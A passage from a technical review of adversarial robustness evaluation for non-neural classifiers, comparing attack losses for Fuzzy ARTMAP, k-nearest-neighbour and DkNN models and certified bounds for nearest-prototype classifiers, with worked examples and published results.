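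If A is the true label, this crowded image has a loss of 1.79 at τ = 0.01, even though the attack has not succeeded. Suppose the budget also contains an adversarial image in which the class-A category again has a value of 0.95, one class-B category has 0.96, and all other categories are far lower.

| τ | Crowded image: share of A | Crowded image: loss | Adversarial image: share of A | Adversarial image: loss | Higher loss |
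|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.15 | 0.38 | 0.97 | crowded |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.79 | 0.27 | 1.31 | crowded |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 2.13 | adversarial |

At τ = 0.01, a perfect optimiser would return the crowded image and miss the adversarial one, so WB-Softmax is not consistent at its default temperature. Halving the temperature to 0.005 puts these two images in the right order but does not make the loss consistent in general. If the 100 categories had choice values of 0.94 instead of 0.92, the crowded image would still have the higher loss.

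The loss can also be low when the model is already wrong. With 100 class-A categories at 0.92 and a single class-B category at 0.95, the model misclassifies the image, but the loss at τ = 0.01 is only 0.18. Further steps may then move the image back across the boundary to the correct class, and the algorithm that Cairns and colleagues print returns the image from the last step. Against another defence, Tramèr and colleagues accepted any image that fooled the model at any step. Doing the same here would add almost no computation, because each step already computes all the choice values.

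Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compares two outputs of a ten-class classifier. In the first, all the classes have nearly equal probabilities and the true class is barely ahead, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.30. In the second, the true class has a probability just under one half and a single wrong class has just over one half, which gives a loss of about 0.69. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first output, which is still correct.

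They also work through a case in which an attack fails even though it maximises cross-entropy perfectly. A linear classifier gives the point (x₁, x₂) the three scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The attack starts at (0, −1), where the first class wins and is correct, and may move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the label is still correct. An attack that maximises the lead of one wrong class over the true class reaches (0.57, −0.43), where the third class wins by 0.57 to 0.43. Lowering the temperature by dividing the scores by 0.5 before the softmax would also solve this case, since a point of highest cross-entropy then lies at about (0.48, −0.36), where the third class wins.

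### How large a lead is enough

The temperature and the number of categories together limit how far the loss and the label can disagree. Let Δ be the winner's lead over the best category of any other class, and let N be the number of categories in those other classes. Each of them has at most e^(−Δ/τ) of the winner's weight, so all of them together have at most N · e^(−Δ/τ). If this is less than 1, the winner's class is sure to hold more than half of the softmax total. The condition is therefore

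Δ > τ · log N

where log is the natural logarithm. In the example with 100 class-B categories, the winner would need a lead of 0.046 at τ = 0.01 but only 0.023 at τ = 0.005. Its actual lead is 0.03.

For a model with 56,000 categories, log N is about 10.9, so at τ = 0.01 the lead has to exceed about 0.11, which is large. If the categories are single stored images, the nearest image of the winning class must be closer than the nearest image of any other class by an average of 0.11 per pixel. Changing every pixel by ε changes the choice value of such a category by at most ε, so an attack can reduce a lead by at most 2ε. This is 0.10 at ε = 0.05, the smallest budget that Cairns and colleagues test. At that budget, every image the attack could fool starts with a lead below 0.11, where the condition gives no guarantee.

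However, the condition describes the worst case, in which all N categories tie just behind the winner. A category that trails the best wrong category by 0.05 has less than 1% of that category's weight, and other categories of the winner's class add weight to that class. The actual risk depends on how many wrong categories are within a few hundredths of the best wrong one.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proved the corresponding bound for ordinary networks. Its loss replaces the highest wrong score with a smoothed maximum over all wrong classes, which changes the gap between the wrong and right scores by at most log(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the bound is 2.2, about a fifth of the 10.9 for a Fuzzy ARTMAP model with 56,000 categories. WB-Softmax can disagree more with the model because its softmax includes many categories per class.

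### The effect of temperature on USPS

Cairns and colleagues measured how the temperature affects the attack on USPS, a dataset of 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits. They attacked 500 correctly classified images with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Budget ε | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 60.1 | 54.1 |
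| 0.30 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| 0.35 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 93.0 |

At ε = 0.20, the choice of temperature strongly affects how robust the model appears. Measured robust accuracy is 46% with τ = 0.10 and 6% with τ = 0.01, and most of the difference arises between τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.05. Larger budgets compensate for a poor temperature, and at ε = 0.35 the attack succeeds on 93% of images even at the least effective temperature. The differences between τ = 0.005 and τ = 0.01 are only a few images and change sign from one budget to another, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better.

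Low temperatures help because they make the gradient follow the categories that can win. At τ = 0.10, a category that trails the best one by 0.1 still has 37% of the best one's weight, so the attack moves the image towards an average of many stored digits, which may resemble none of them. At τ = 0.01, the same category has less than a hundredth of a percent of the best one's weight. The lead condition is also easier to meet at low temperatures. The USPS model has about 6,000 categories, so the necessary lead is 0.087 at τ = 0.01 but 0.87 at τ = 0.10, nearly the whole range of the choice values.

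Cairns and colleagues write that τ = 0.01 gave the strongest and most stable attacks across datasets, but they tabulate the comparison only for USPS, which produces by far the fewest categories of the four datasets. The worst-case lead grows slowly with the number of categories, reaching only 0.116 for the 114,000 categories of EMNIST-Letters, but the number of close competitors could grow much faster. The missing results matter most for MNIST, where the attack fails on 11% of images at the largest budget. Results at several temperatures would help show whether those images are robust or the loss is misdirecting the attack.

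### Numerical trouble at low temperatures

Computer arithmetic limits how far an attacker can lower the temperature to bring the loss closer to the model. Cairns and colleagues mention that very small temperatures can cause numerical instability, but they don't describe it. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain what goes wrong in ordinary classifiers. They write the loss as log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m measures how far the true class leads all the others combined. In 32-bit arithmetic, e⁻ᵐ becomes too small to change the 1 once m exceeds about 16.6, so standard software returns a loss of exactly zero. It also returns a zero gradient for the true class's score, while the gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero until m reaches about 88.

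WB-Softmax divides the lead in choice value by τ before applying the softmax. Against a single close competitor, m passes 16.6 at a lead of 0.166 if τ = 0.01, and at half that lead if τ = 0.005. Beyond this point, the computed gradient still points towards the wrong categories but no longer away from the right ones, so the attack has the same inconsistent objective as the attack on the detectors. This does little harm for single stored images, because any pixel between the two stored values moves away from the right image as it moves towards the wrong one. With τ = 0.01, the gradient disappears completely only at a lead of about 0.88, which is hardly possible, but with τ = 0.001 a lead of 0.088 would be enough.

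Overflow is easier to avoid. Choice values are often close to 1, so at the paper's default of τ = 0.01 the formula produces numbers near e¹⁰⁰. A direct implementation would fail because 32-bit arithmetic can't represent anything above about e⁸⁸. Standard softmax functions subtract the largest score first, which keeps the exponentials small and leaves the shares unchanged.

The scores in ordinary networks may already be so far apart that the attacker needs a higher temperature. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which is equivalent to raising the temperature. Rescaling is not always enough, however. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a defence whose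 largest logit was near 0 and whose others were near −200, and accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the distance to each wrong class's target vector brought accuracy below 0.5%.

An attacker can adjust the temperature at every step instead of fixing it in advance. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, and derives a better scaling factor for it. The loss with this factor outperformed plain cross-entropy and several margin losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

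The simple form of this rule would work badly for Fuzzy ARTMAP. If τ equals the current lead, every category that trails the winner by that lead has 1/e of the winner's weight, so three of them together outweigh it. Setting τ to the lead divided by a little more than log N would satisfy the consistency condition. With 56,000 categories, τ would be about a twelfth of the lead, so m could not exceed about 12, which is below 16.6. An attacker could therefore avoid both problems in 32-bit arithmetic, at least until the lead approaches zero and the temperature has to stop shrinking.

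### Sum, maximum or margin

The crowding problem comes from adding up categories, so an attacker could apply the softmax to only the largest choice value in each class. The 100 class-B categories would then count as one, and class A's share in the crowded image would be 95% instead of 17%. With ten classes, N in the lead condition would fall from tens of thousands to 9.

The attacker can also drop the softmax and maximise the margin,

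M = (largest choice value of any wrong category) − (largest choice value of any right category)

M is positive exactly when the model is wrong, ignoring ties. Robey and colleagues prove for classifiers in general that maximising such a margin perfectly finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. M is also the low-temperature limit of WB-Softmax. Its loss equals log(1 + R), where R is the total weight of the wrong categories divided by that of the right ones, so maximising the loss is the same as maximising τ · log R. As τ approaches 0, the largest term dominates each total and τ · log R approaches M.

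| Loss | Lead that guarantees agreement (τ = 0.01, 56,000 categories, ten classes) | Categories that determine the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over categories (WB-Softmax) | 0.11 | all, by weight |
| Softmax over the largest value per class | 0.02 | the best of each class |
| Margin | any lead above 0 | the best right and the best wrong |

The drawback of the margin loss is that its gradient can jump whenever the leading category changes. Ding and colleagues found the gradients of a hard margin unstable when they used it to train networks, and noted that it ignores most of the scores. Cairns and colleagues chose the sum for a similar reason. Suppose the three nearest right categories have softmax weights in the ratio 4 : 3 : 3, and that at some pixel the heaviest is brighter than the input and the other two are darker. If the wrong categories contribute no gradient there, the margin loss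 darkens the pixel, which brings the image closer to the other two right categories. The sum brightens it, because those two categories together outweigh the heaviest one.

This argument applies only to the right categories. To fool the model, the attacker has to push every right category below the best wrong one, so it makes sense to count them all. On the wrong side one winner is enough, and adding up the others is what allows a crowd to mislead the attack. A loss could therefore sum over the right categories and take only the largest wrong one:

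M′ = (largest choice value of any wrong category) − τ · log Σ_right exp(Tⱼ/τ)

The smoothed term is never smaller than the largest right choice value, so M′ never exceeds M, and the model is wrong whenever M′ is positive. This fits the principle of Robey and colleagues that an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the classification error. They also propose smoothing the maximum over the wrong classes, which gives an upper bound rather than the lower bound they describe. A smoothed maximum is at least as large as the true one, as the bound of Ding and colleagues confirms.

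The published evidence doesn't settle which loss is best for Fuzzy ARTMAP. Cairns and colleagues checked whether the smooth loss beats hard winner-take-all optimisation at ε = 0.35, but they report only a tick for each of the four datasets, with no numbers. They also don't define the hard version. If it used the gradient of the label, which is zero, almost any working attack would have beaten it, and the check would have no bearing on the margin. The USPS results at 0.005 and 0.01 are so close that the margin might do about as well as the sum, at least on that dataset.

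The margin has worked well on ordinary networks. Robey and colleagues maximised it separately for each wrong class and kept the best result. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of this attack gave robust accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's much slower combination of four attacks. But no single loss is best on every model, according to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which proposes switching losses partway through PGD. An attack on Fuzzy ARTMAP could do the same by starting with the sum and finishing with the margin.

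## Surrogate losses for nearest-neighbour votes

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) classifies an input by a vote among the k stored examples closest to it, usually by Euclidean distance. With k = 1, the vote is a winner-take-all decision that a softmax can replace, as in WB-Softmax. With a larger k, a loss that rewards closeness to individual examples can mislead the attacker.

### What decides a vote

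Suppose k = 3, the true label is A, and the stored examples closest to the input lie at these distances:

| Class | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The three nearest examples are the B example at 0.30 and the A examples at 0.50 and 0.52, so A wins by two votes to one. The result would be the same if the first B example were at distance zero, or if the third A example were ten times as far away. To change the label, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.04 and bring the second B example closer than the second A example.

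A similar test works for any odd k when there are two classes. A majority takes m = (k + 1)/2 votes. Let aₘ be the distance from the input to the m-th closest example of the true class, and bₘ the distance to the m-th closest example of the other class. Counting outwards from the input, whichever class reaches m examples first has the majority. The margin

M = aₘ − bₘ

is therefore positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it has a slope almost everywhere. Like the gradient of the Fuzzy ARTMAP margin, however, its gradient can jump. With more than two classes the test is no longer exact, because a class can win without a majority. At k = 75 with ten classes, nine votes can be enough.

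An attacker might instead search the regions in which the label is constant. A one-neighbour classifier has at most one such region per stored example. For larger k, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) counts one region for every possible set of k neighbours. With 2,000 stored examples, that gives 2,000 regions at k = 1 and about 1.3 billion at k = 3, though many may be empty.

Moving the input by a Euclidean distance r changes its distance to any stored example by at most r, so the set of k nearest neighbours stays the same as long as 2r is less than the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances. In the example, this allows moves of just under 0.02. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result for learned distance functions. The condition can be much stricter than is needed to preserve the label, since replacing one A example with another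 changes the set but not the vote.

### Votes inside a network

Pixel distances work fairly well for digits and badly for photographs. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, moved the search into the hidden layers of a trained neural network. Their classifier, DkNN, stores every layer's output for every training example. For a new input, it finds the k training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer, by cosine similarity, and pools their labels. It then counts the evidence against each class j:

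α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

DkNN compares this count with the counts for a held-out calibration set of correctly labelled examples. A class's score is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high. DkNN outputs the class with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility. A higher count never raises the score, so apart from ties, the output is the class with the most votes over all layers. With k = 75 and four layers, there are 300 votes.

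Papernot and McDaniel argued that an attacker would have to match training examples of the wrong class at every layer, starting with the first. They tested this with an adaptive attack that pairs each input with a guide, the wrong-class example whose first-layer output is most similar to the input's. The attack then alters the input to bring its first-layer output as close to the guide's as the budget allows. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.3.

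Papernot and McDaniel did far better in the same study with an ordinary attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. They ran it on the underlying network and ignored the neighbours. At the smaller budget of 0.25, the resulting images reduced DkNN's accuracy to 16.8%. The adaptive attack's low success rate was therefore poor evidence of robustness.

### The soft-min and the single nearest neighbour

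The earliest of the four main surrogates is the soft-min that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016. It gives each stored example z the weight

exp(−‖z − x‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z′ − x‖²)

where the sum runs over all stored examples z′, and then adds up the weights by label. This is the construction of WB-Softmax with squared Euclidean distances in place of choice values and a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues applied it only to k = 1, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST in their first experiment.

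The soft-min preserves the ranking of the stored examples and approaches the one-neighbour rule as the temperature falls. It contains no k, so this is the wrong limit when the classifier uses more than one neighbour. In the example with k = 3, class A wins the vote but has a share of only 0.46 at temperature 1, counting only the six examples listed. At temperature 0.01, its share is about one in eight million, because the single B example at 0.30 outweighs all the others. *SoftStep* (2025), a paper on neighbour-based regression, raises a related objection: softmax weights give every stored example some influence, whereas kNN gives none to those outside the nearest k. Giving those examples zero weight would bring back the hard selection that the attacker wanted to remove.

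### A soft threshold

Sitawarin and Wagner built their 2019 attack around the distance at which an example gets a vote. The attacker chooses m training examples x₁, …, xₘ as guides and looks for the change δ that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · σ(‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖ − η), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu))

The weight wᵢ is 1 for guides from the attacker's target class and −1 for guides from the true class. The sigmoid σ is close to 0 for a guide well inside the threshold η and close to 1 for one well outside, and the steepness α sets how abruptly it changes. If all the guides come from the target class, the sum is a soft count of those still too far away to vote.

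This reflects how the rule counts every neighbour within the threshold equally, whatever its distance. In the example, η is 0.52, the distance to the third neighbour. With α = 100, the B example at 0.30 already counts as a vote and has practically no pull on the input. The one at 0.56 pulls about seven times as hard as the one at 0.58, so the attack mainly moves the input towards the example that can change the result.

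The loss ignores changes in the threshold η, which Sitawarin and Wagner fixed at the average distance from a training example to its k-th neighbour because updating it would have required a new neighbour search at every step. They also fixed the guides at the start and took all of them from one wrong class, so the negative weights were never used and the loss has no term for the true class.

Suppose the attack moves the input so that the second B example is at 0.51 and the first two A examples are at 0.47 and 0.49. A still wins, because the real threshold has shrunk to 0.49, which excludes the second B example. The fixed threshold of 0.52 includes two B examples, which should be enough for a majority.

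### Results on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner compared this attack with two simpler ones that need no gradient. The mean attack finds the wrong class whose average image is closest to the input, then moves the input straight towards that average until the label changes. The naive attack moves the input towards the average of a small group of wrong-class examples instead. The group starts with the nearest wrong-class example and adds similar examples of the same class until it has enough for a majority, which is 38 when k = 75.

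The table gives their results on MNIST with k = 75. The L2 change is the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations.

| Attack | kNN accuracy (%) | kNN L2 change | DkNN accuracy (%) | DkNN L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74 | – | 98.83 | – |
| Mean | 5.89 | 8.61 | 13.13 | 4.41 |
| Naive | 78.34 | 8.60 | – | – |
| First-layer guide, 0.2 per pixel | – | – | 88.91 | 2.66 |
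| First-layer guide, L2 penalty | – | – | 16.02 | 3.46 |
| Sigmoid, 0.2 per pixel | 85.14 | 5.28 | 17.44 | 3.48 |
| Sigmoid, L2 penalty | 9.89 | 6.57 | 0.00 | 2.16 |

The choice of loss greatly affected DkNN's accuracy under attack. With a per-pixel budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.91% under Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack, which uses a first-layer guide, and 17.44% under the sigmoid attack. The sigmoid attack also made larger changes within that budget, so Sitawarin and Wagner reran both attacks with nearly equal L2 changes of about 3.4. Accuracy was then 50.04% under Papernot and McDaniel's attack and 0.59% under the sigmoid attack.

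The sigmoid attack's goal is easier to reach because it requires only most of the votes, not a copy of one example's representation. In the digits that Sitawarin and Wagner illustrate, the adversarial images still have mostly correct neighbours at the first layer, but almost all their neighbours at the last layer are from the wrong class. An attacker can therefore win the overall vote without winning the first layer, contrary to what Papernot and McDaniel had argued.

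The results for plain kNN, 85.14% accuracy under the per-pixel attack and 9.89% under the L2 attack, are harder to interpret because the attacks' budgets aren't comparable. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2, the most the per-pixel attack allows, gives a Euclidean length of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, and the average successful L2 attack made a larger change than that. The L2 attack has no hard limit on size, only a penalty. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that the per-pixel attack may do poorly because 0.2 is too small, or because a per-pixel limit suits a Euclidean classifier badly. The loss may also be a cause. With their setting of α = 4, its slope is about 750 times smaller for a guide 2 units outside the threshold than for one at the threshold, and pixel distances between digits can easily differ by 2 units.

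The mean attack fooled plain kNN more often than the L2 sigmoid attack, but its changes were 31% larger on average and sometimes left visible anomalies. The naive attack did surprisingly poorly, which Sitawarin and Wagner attribute to the choice of examples. The wrong-class example nearest to the input may be untypical of its class and surrounded by examples of the right class.

*AdvKnn* points out that, even at k = 1, the shortest route to the decision boundary may not lead straight towards a stored example, although Sitawarin and Wagner described that direction as optimal. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.2), the only stored example of the correct class is at (0.2, 0.4), and the only one of a wrong class is at (0.6, 0.4). The boundary is the vertical line x = 0.4. Moving horizontally reaches it after a distance of 0.2, while moving towards the wrong-class example takes 0.224.

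### Updating the threshold and the neighbours

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, repaired most of these faults. They replaced the sigmoid with a hinge and minimised

Σᵢ max{wᵢ(‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖²

where Δ is a tiny constant that prevents ties and c sets the penalty on the size of the change. A wrong-class guide keeps pulling at full strength until it gets a vote, however far away it is, and then stops. Half of the guides now come from the true class, and these push the input away until they are outside the threshold. The attack updates both the threshold and the guides every 20 steps or so. It also starts from several nearby wrong-class examples as well as from the original image, and keeps the smallest successful change it finds. If k is odd, there are k + 1 guides and the threshold is current, every term of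 the sum can reach zero only when the target class has a majority.

They measured the improvement on a task small enough for an exact method, telling 3s from 5s with 2,000 stored digits. At k = 1, the smallest changes that altered the label had an average L2 length of 2.48. The hinge attack's changes averaged 2.75, or 11% longer than necessary, and the sigmoid attack's averaged 3.43, or 39% longer. At k = 5, where the exact method was too slow, the hinge attack averaged 3.09 and the sigmoid attack 3.98. They tested all the repairs together, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from updating the threshold.

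On the full MNIST dataset, the average change needed to fool plain kNN at k = 5 fell from 3.32 to 2.19, and for DkNN it fell from 1.99 to 1.75. Under a standard attack, the change needed was 1.40 for the same network without neighbour search and 2.83 for a version adversarially trained on attacked images. DkNN therefore made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but adversarial training helped more.

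The weaker attack had also made one of Sitawarin and Wagner's own proposals look more robust than it was. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) suggested a vote at a single late layer of a network. Against this vote combined with adversarial training, the old attack needed an average change of 2.93 and failed on 3% of images, which made the combination look slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network alone. The new attack needed only 2.30 and never failed, so the apparent advantage came from the old attack's weakness.

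### Training a network to imitate the vote

*AdvKnn* removes stored examples from the loss altogether. Its imitation network is a single fully connected layer, which the attacker trains on the features in which the target looks for neighbours. For each input, let p_c be the share of the k neighbours that belong to class c, q_c the imitation's estimate of that share, and t the label that kNN outputs. Training minimises

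λ · (−log q_t) + Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

with λ = 0.3. The first term teaches the imitation which class wins, and the second teaches it the division of the votes. A narrow win and a unanimous one therefore produce different outputs, even though kNN gives both the same label. The attacker then runs FGSM or BIM on the imitation.

This keeps the effect of k but drops the positions of the neighbours, so the imitation can be accurate on ordinary images and still have gradients that point the wrong way near a particular boundary. On MNIST its accuracy was 98.75%, compared with 98.98% for the kNN it imitated. That kNN searched the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, so its results are not comparable with those for plain kNN.

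Attacks through the imitation were usually stronger than attacks on the underlying network, but attacking the underlying network already caused most of the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, BIM reduced DkNN's accuracy to 16.80% through the underlying network and to 5.97% through the imitation. The imitation helped FGSM more, lowering accuracy from 54.90% to 28.08%. On Fashion-MNIST, the imitation made BIM slightly weaker against kNN, leaving accuracy at 7.54% instead of 5.82%. *AdvKnn* also reports a DkNN accuracy of 5.71% on MNIST with an average L2 change of 1.49, both lower than the sigmoid attack's 17.44% and 3.48.

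Credibility offered limited protection against these attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner found in 2019 that rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 would reduce accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, yet 28% of the adversarial images at ε = 0.2 would still pass. The images in *AdvKnn* had an average credibility of 0.46 at an L2 change of about 3.0. When Sitawarin and Wagner sought very high credibility by requiring all of DkNN's neighbours to come from the wrong class, the average change rose to 4.03, which was plainly visible.

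### Averaging distances by class

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, returned to stored examples but included every class. Before the attack starts, they find the K examples of each class c that are closest to the original input, either in pixel space or at a chosen layer. With Euclidean distance, the ASK (adversarial soft kNN) loss is

S_c = exp(−(average distance to the K examples of class c) / τ)

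L = −log(S_y / Σ_c S_c)

where y is the true label. The attacker maximises L with PGD. For a target that votes at several layers, the attacker maximises a weighted sum of the losses at those layers.

The softmax has one entry per class, so many distant examples cannot together outweigh the winner as they can in WB-Softmax. Each of a class's K examples also counts equally in the average, which is closer to an equal vote than the soft-min is. But the loss has no threshold, so an example that would never get a vote can affect it strongly. In the example with k = 3, the average distance is 0.64 for A and 0.48 for B. With τ = 0.03, class A's share is only 0.5%, although A wins the vote. Most of the difference comes from the A example at 0.90, which has no vote. Like the sigmoid loss, the ASK loss also has the fault that its K examples stay fixed during the attack.

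Wang and colleagues tested the loss on DkNN models built on adversarially trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives DkNN's accuracy at a budget of 8/255 with k = 5, for votes at the third and fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks.

| Dataset and layers | ASK (%) | *AdvKnn* (%) | Sigmoid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, block 3 | 35.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
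| CIFAR-10, block 4 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 41.0 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| Imagenette, block 3 | 34.4 | 58.8 | 51.4 |
| Imagenette, block 4 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 56.5 |
| Imagenette, both | 34.5 | 50.5 | 58.4 |

ASK won every comparison by at least 13 percentage points. However, Wang and colleagues ran all three attacks for 20 steps, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner had originally used 400. Wang and colleagues also compared ASK with the 2019 sigmoid attack instead of its stronger successor, the hinge attack. The results therefore show that ASK is much better at 20 steps, but not how it compares with the hinge attack.

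Using nearby examples accounted for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues chose the examples at random, accuracy at block 3 on CIFAR-10 rose from 35.1% to 46.4%, still well below the accuracy under the two older attacks. The attacker did not need to know k exactly. Against a vote at both blocks with k = 75, using 15 examples per class reduced accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 40.8% when K matched k.

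The attack failed mostly on images whose original vote was lopsided. All 50 nearest neighbours were in the right class for 87% of the images on which the attack failed, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded. Images with such lopsided votes may really be far from a boundary, but a loss based on fixed examples may also be least useful when the input has to change a lot.

Wang and colleagues also attacked kNN directly on MNIST pixels. With k = 5, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 76.4% at a budget of 40/255 (about 0.16) and to 70.5% at 60/255 (about 0.24). The sigmoid attack had left accuracy at 85.14% with a budget of 0.2. The values of k differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that the 85.14% figure overstated kNN's robustness to per-pixel changes.

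### Soft membership

These attacks date from 2016 to 2022, and no newer white-box test of a neighbour vote seems to have replaced them. Recent evaluations cover related models that do not vote. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) examines detectors that score each part of an image by its distance to the closest stored example. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) studies classifiers that add up smooth similarities to training examples, and finds one type harder to attack than a fully connected network on most of the Fashion-MNIST images tested. Both kinds of model produce scores that vary continuously with the input, so the attacker does not need a surrogate for a vote count.

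Newer tools could give a loss that matches a nearest-neighbour vote more closely. *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (2020) replaces the hard choice of the k nearest examples with soft memberships, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to k, and uses them to train kNN classifiers. *Fast LapSum* (2026) computes soft memberships for as many as a million items. One of its applications is an attack that chooses which K pixels of an image to recolour. As in BPDA, the attack uses the soft choice only to compute the derivative.

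An attacker could apply the same operator to stored examples by summing the memberships for each class and maximising the best wrong class's lead over the true class. The threshold would then move with the input, and all examples well inside it would count almost equally. Each step would require the distance from the input to every training example, which Sitawarin and Wagner avoided in 2019 to save computation. The WB-Softmax attack already requires a comparable amount of computation on MNIST.

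## Nearest-prototype classifiers and exact answers

A nearest-prototype classifier gives an input the label of the closest stored prototype, as a one-neighbour classifier does with its training examples. It learns where to place the prototypes, so a few hundred per class, or even one, can replace the whole training set. For some of these classifiers, researchers can calculate the exact size of the smallest change that alters a label. An attack gives only an upper limit on that size, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes of gradient-based attacks in general, because the attack may miss a smaller change. Comparing the two values shows how much the attack overestimated the smallest change.

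### A training loss that doubles as an attack loss

Kohonen introduced this kind of classifier in 1988 as learning vector quantization (LVQ), with a heuristic rule for moving the prototypes. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which Sato and Yamada published in the mid-1990s, uses gradient descent on a loss instead. Let d⁺ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of the right class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. The loss is

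μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

μ ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right, so it is as reliable a guide for a perfect optimiser as the margin loss. Training lowers μ by moving the prototypes. An attacker can use the same function as a loss, holding the prototypes fixed and moving the input to raise μ, and so doesn't need to invent a surrogate.

However, PGD can fail because the gradient of μ can lead it away from the decision boundary. The gradient is proportional to d⁻ · ∇d⁺ − d⁺ · ∇d⁻, so when the correct prototype is much closer than the wrong one, the push away from the correct prototype outweighs the pull towards the wrong one. Suppose the correct prototype is at 0.3 on a line, the wrong one is at 0.7, and the input is at 0.2. GLVQ normally uses squared Euclidean distances, so d⁺ = 0.01, d⁻ = 0.25 and μ = −0.92. The boundary is at 0.5, to the right of the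 input, but the slope of μ at the input is about −1.2, so μ increases to the left. Without a random start, PGD moves left until it reaches 0, where μ has risen to −0.69 and the input is still classified correctly. With a budget of 0.35, the attack could have crossed the boundary by moving right.

The plain difference d⁺ − d⁻ avoids this problem. With squared Euclidean distances, its gradient is 2(w⁻ − w⁺), where w⁺ and w⁻ are the two nearest prototypes. This gradient points straight across the boundary between them wherever the input is. Near the boundary, d⁺ and d⁻ are almost equal, and the gradients of the two losses point in almost the same direction.

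### A guarantee from the triangle inequality

The same two distances also give a lower limit on the smallest adversarial change, provided they are ordinary distances and not squared ones. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r. The nearest right prototype is then at most d⁺ + r away, and the nearest wrong one at least d⁻ − r. The label cannot flip while the first is smaller than the second, so every change smaller than

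(d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

is safe. With d⁺ = 3 and d⁻ = 5, the safe radius is 1.

This quantity is the hypothesis margin. The name comes from a different definition, which is how far all the prototypes could move without changing the input's label. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved that it is also a lower bound on the size of an adversarial change, for any distance that comes from a norm. Once the classifier has found the two distances, computing this bound takes only one more arithmetic operation. The bound applies only to changes measured with the same norm as the classifier's distance.

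How cautious the guarantee is depends on where the prototypes are. With Euclidean distance, the boundary between two prototypes is a flat plane halfway between them, and the input's distance from that plane is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖) = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 × (d⁻ + d⁺)/‖w⁺ − w⁻‖

The last factor is never below 1. It equals 1 only when the input lies on the straight line between the two prototypes. For d⁺ = 3 and d⁻ = 5, the distance between the prototypes makes a large difference:

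| Distance between prototypes | Guaranteed safe radius | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

The boundary is flat because the ‖x‖² term in ‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·w + ‖w‖² is the same for every prototype and cancels when distances are compared. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) use the same expansion in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* to show that a set of prototypes has nearly the structure of an ordinary fully connected layer.

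### The exact smallest change

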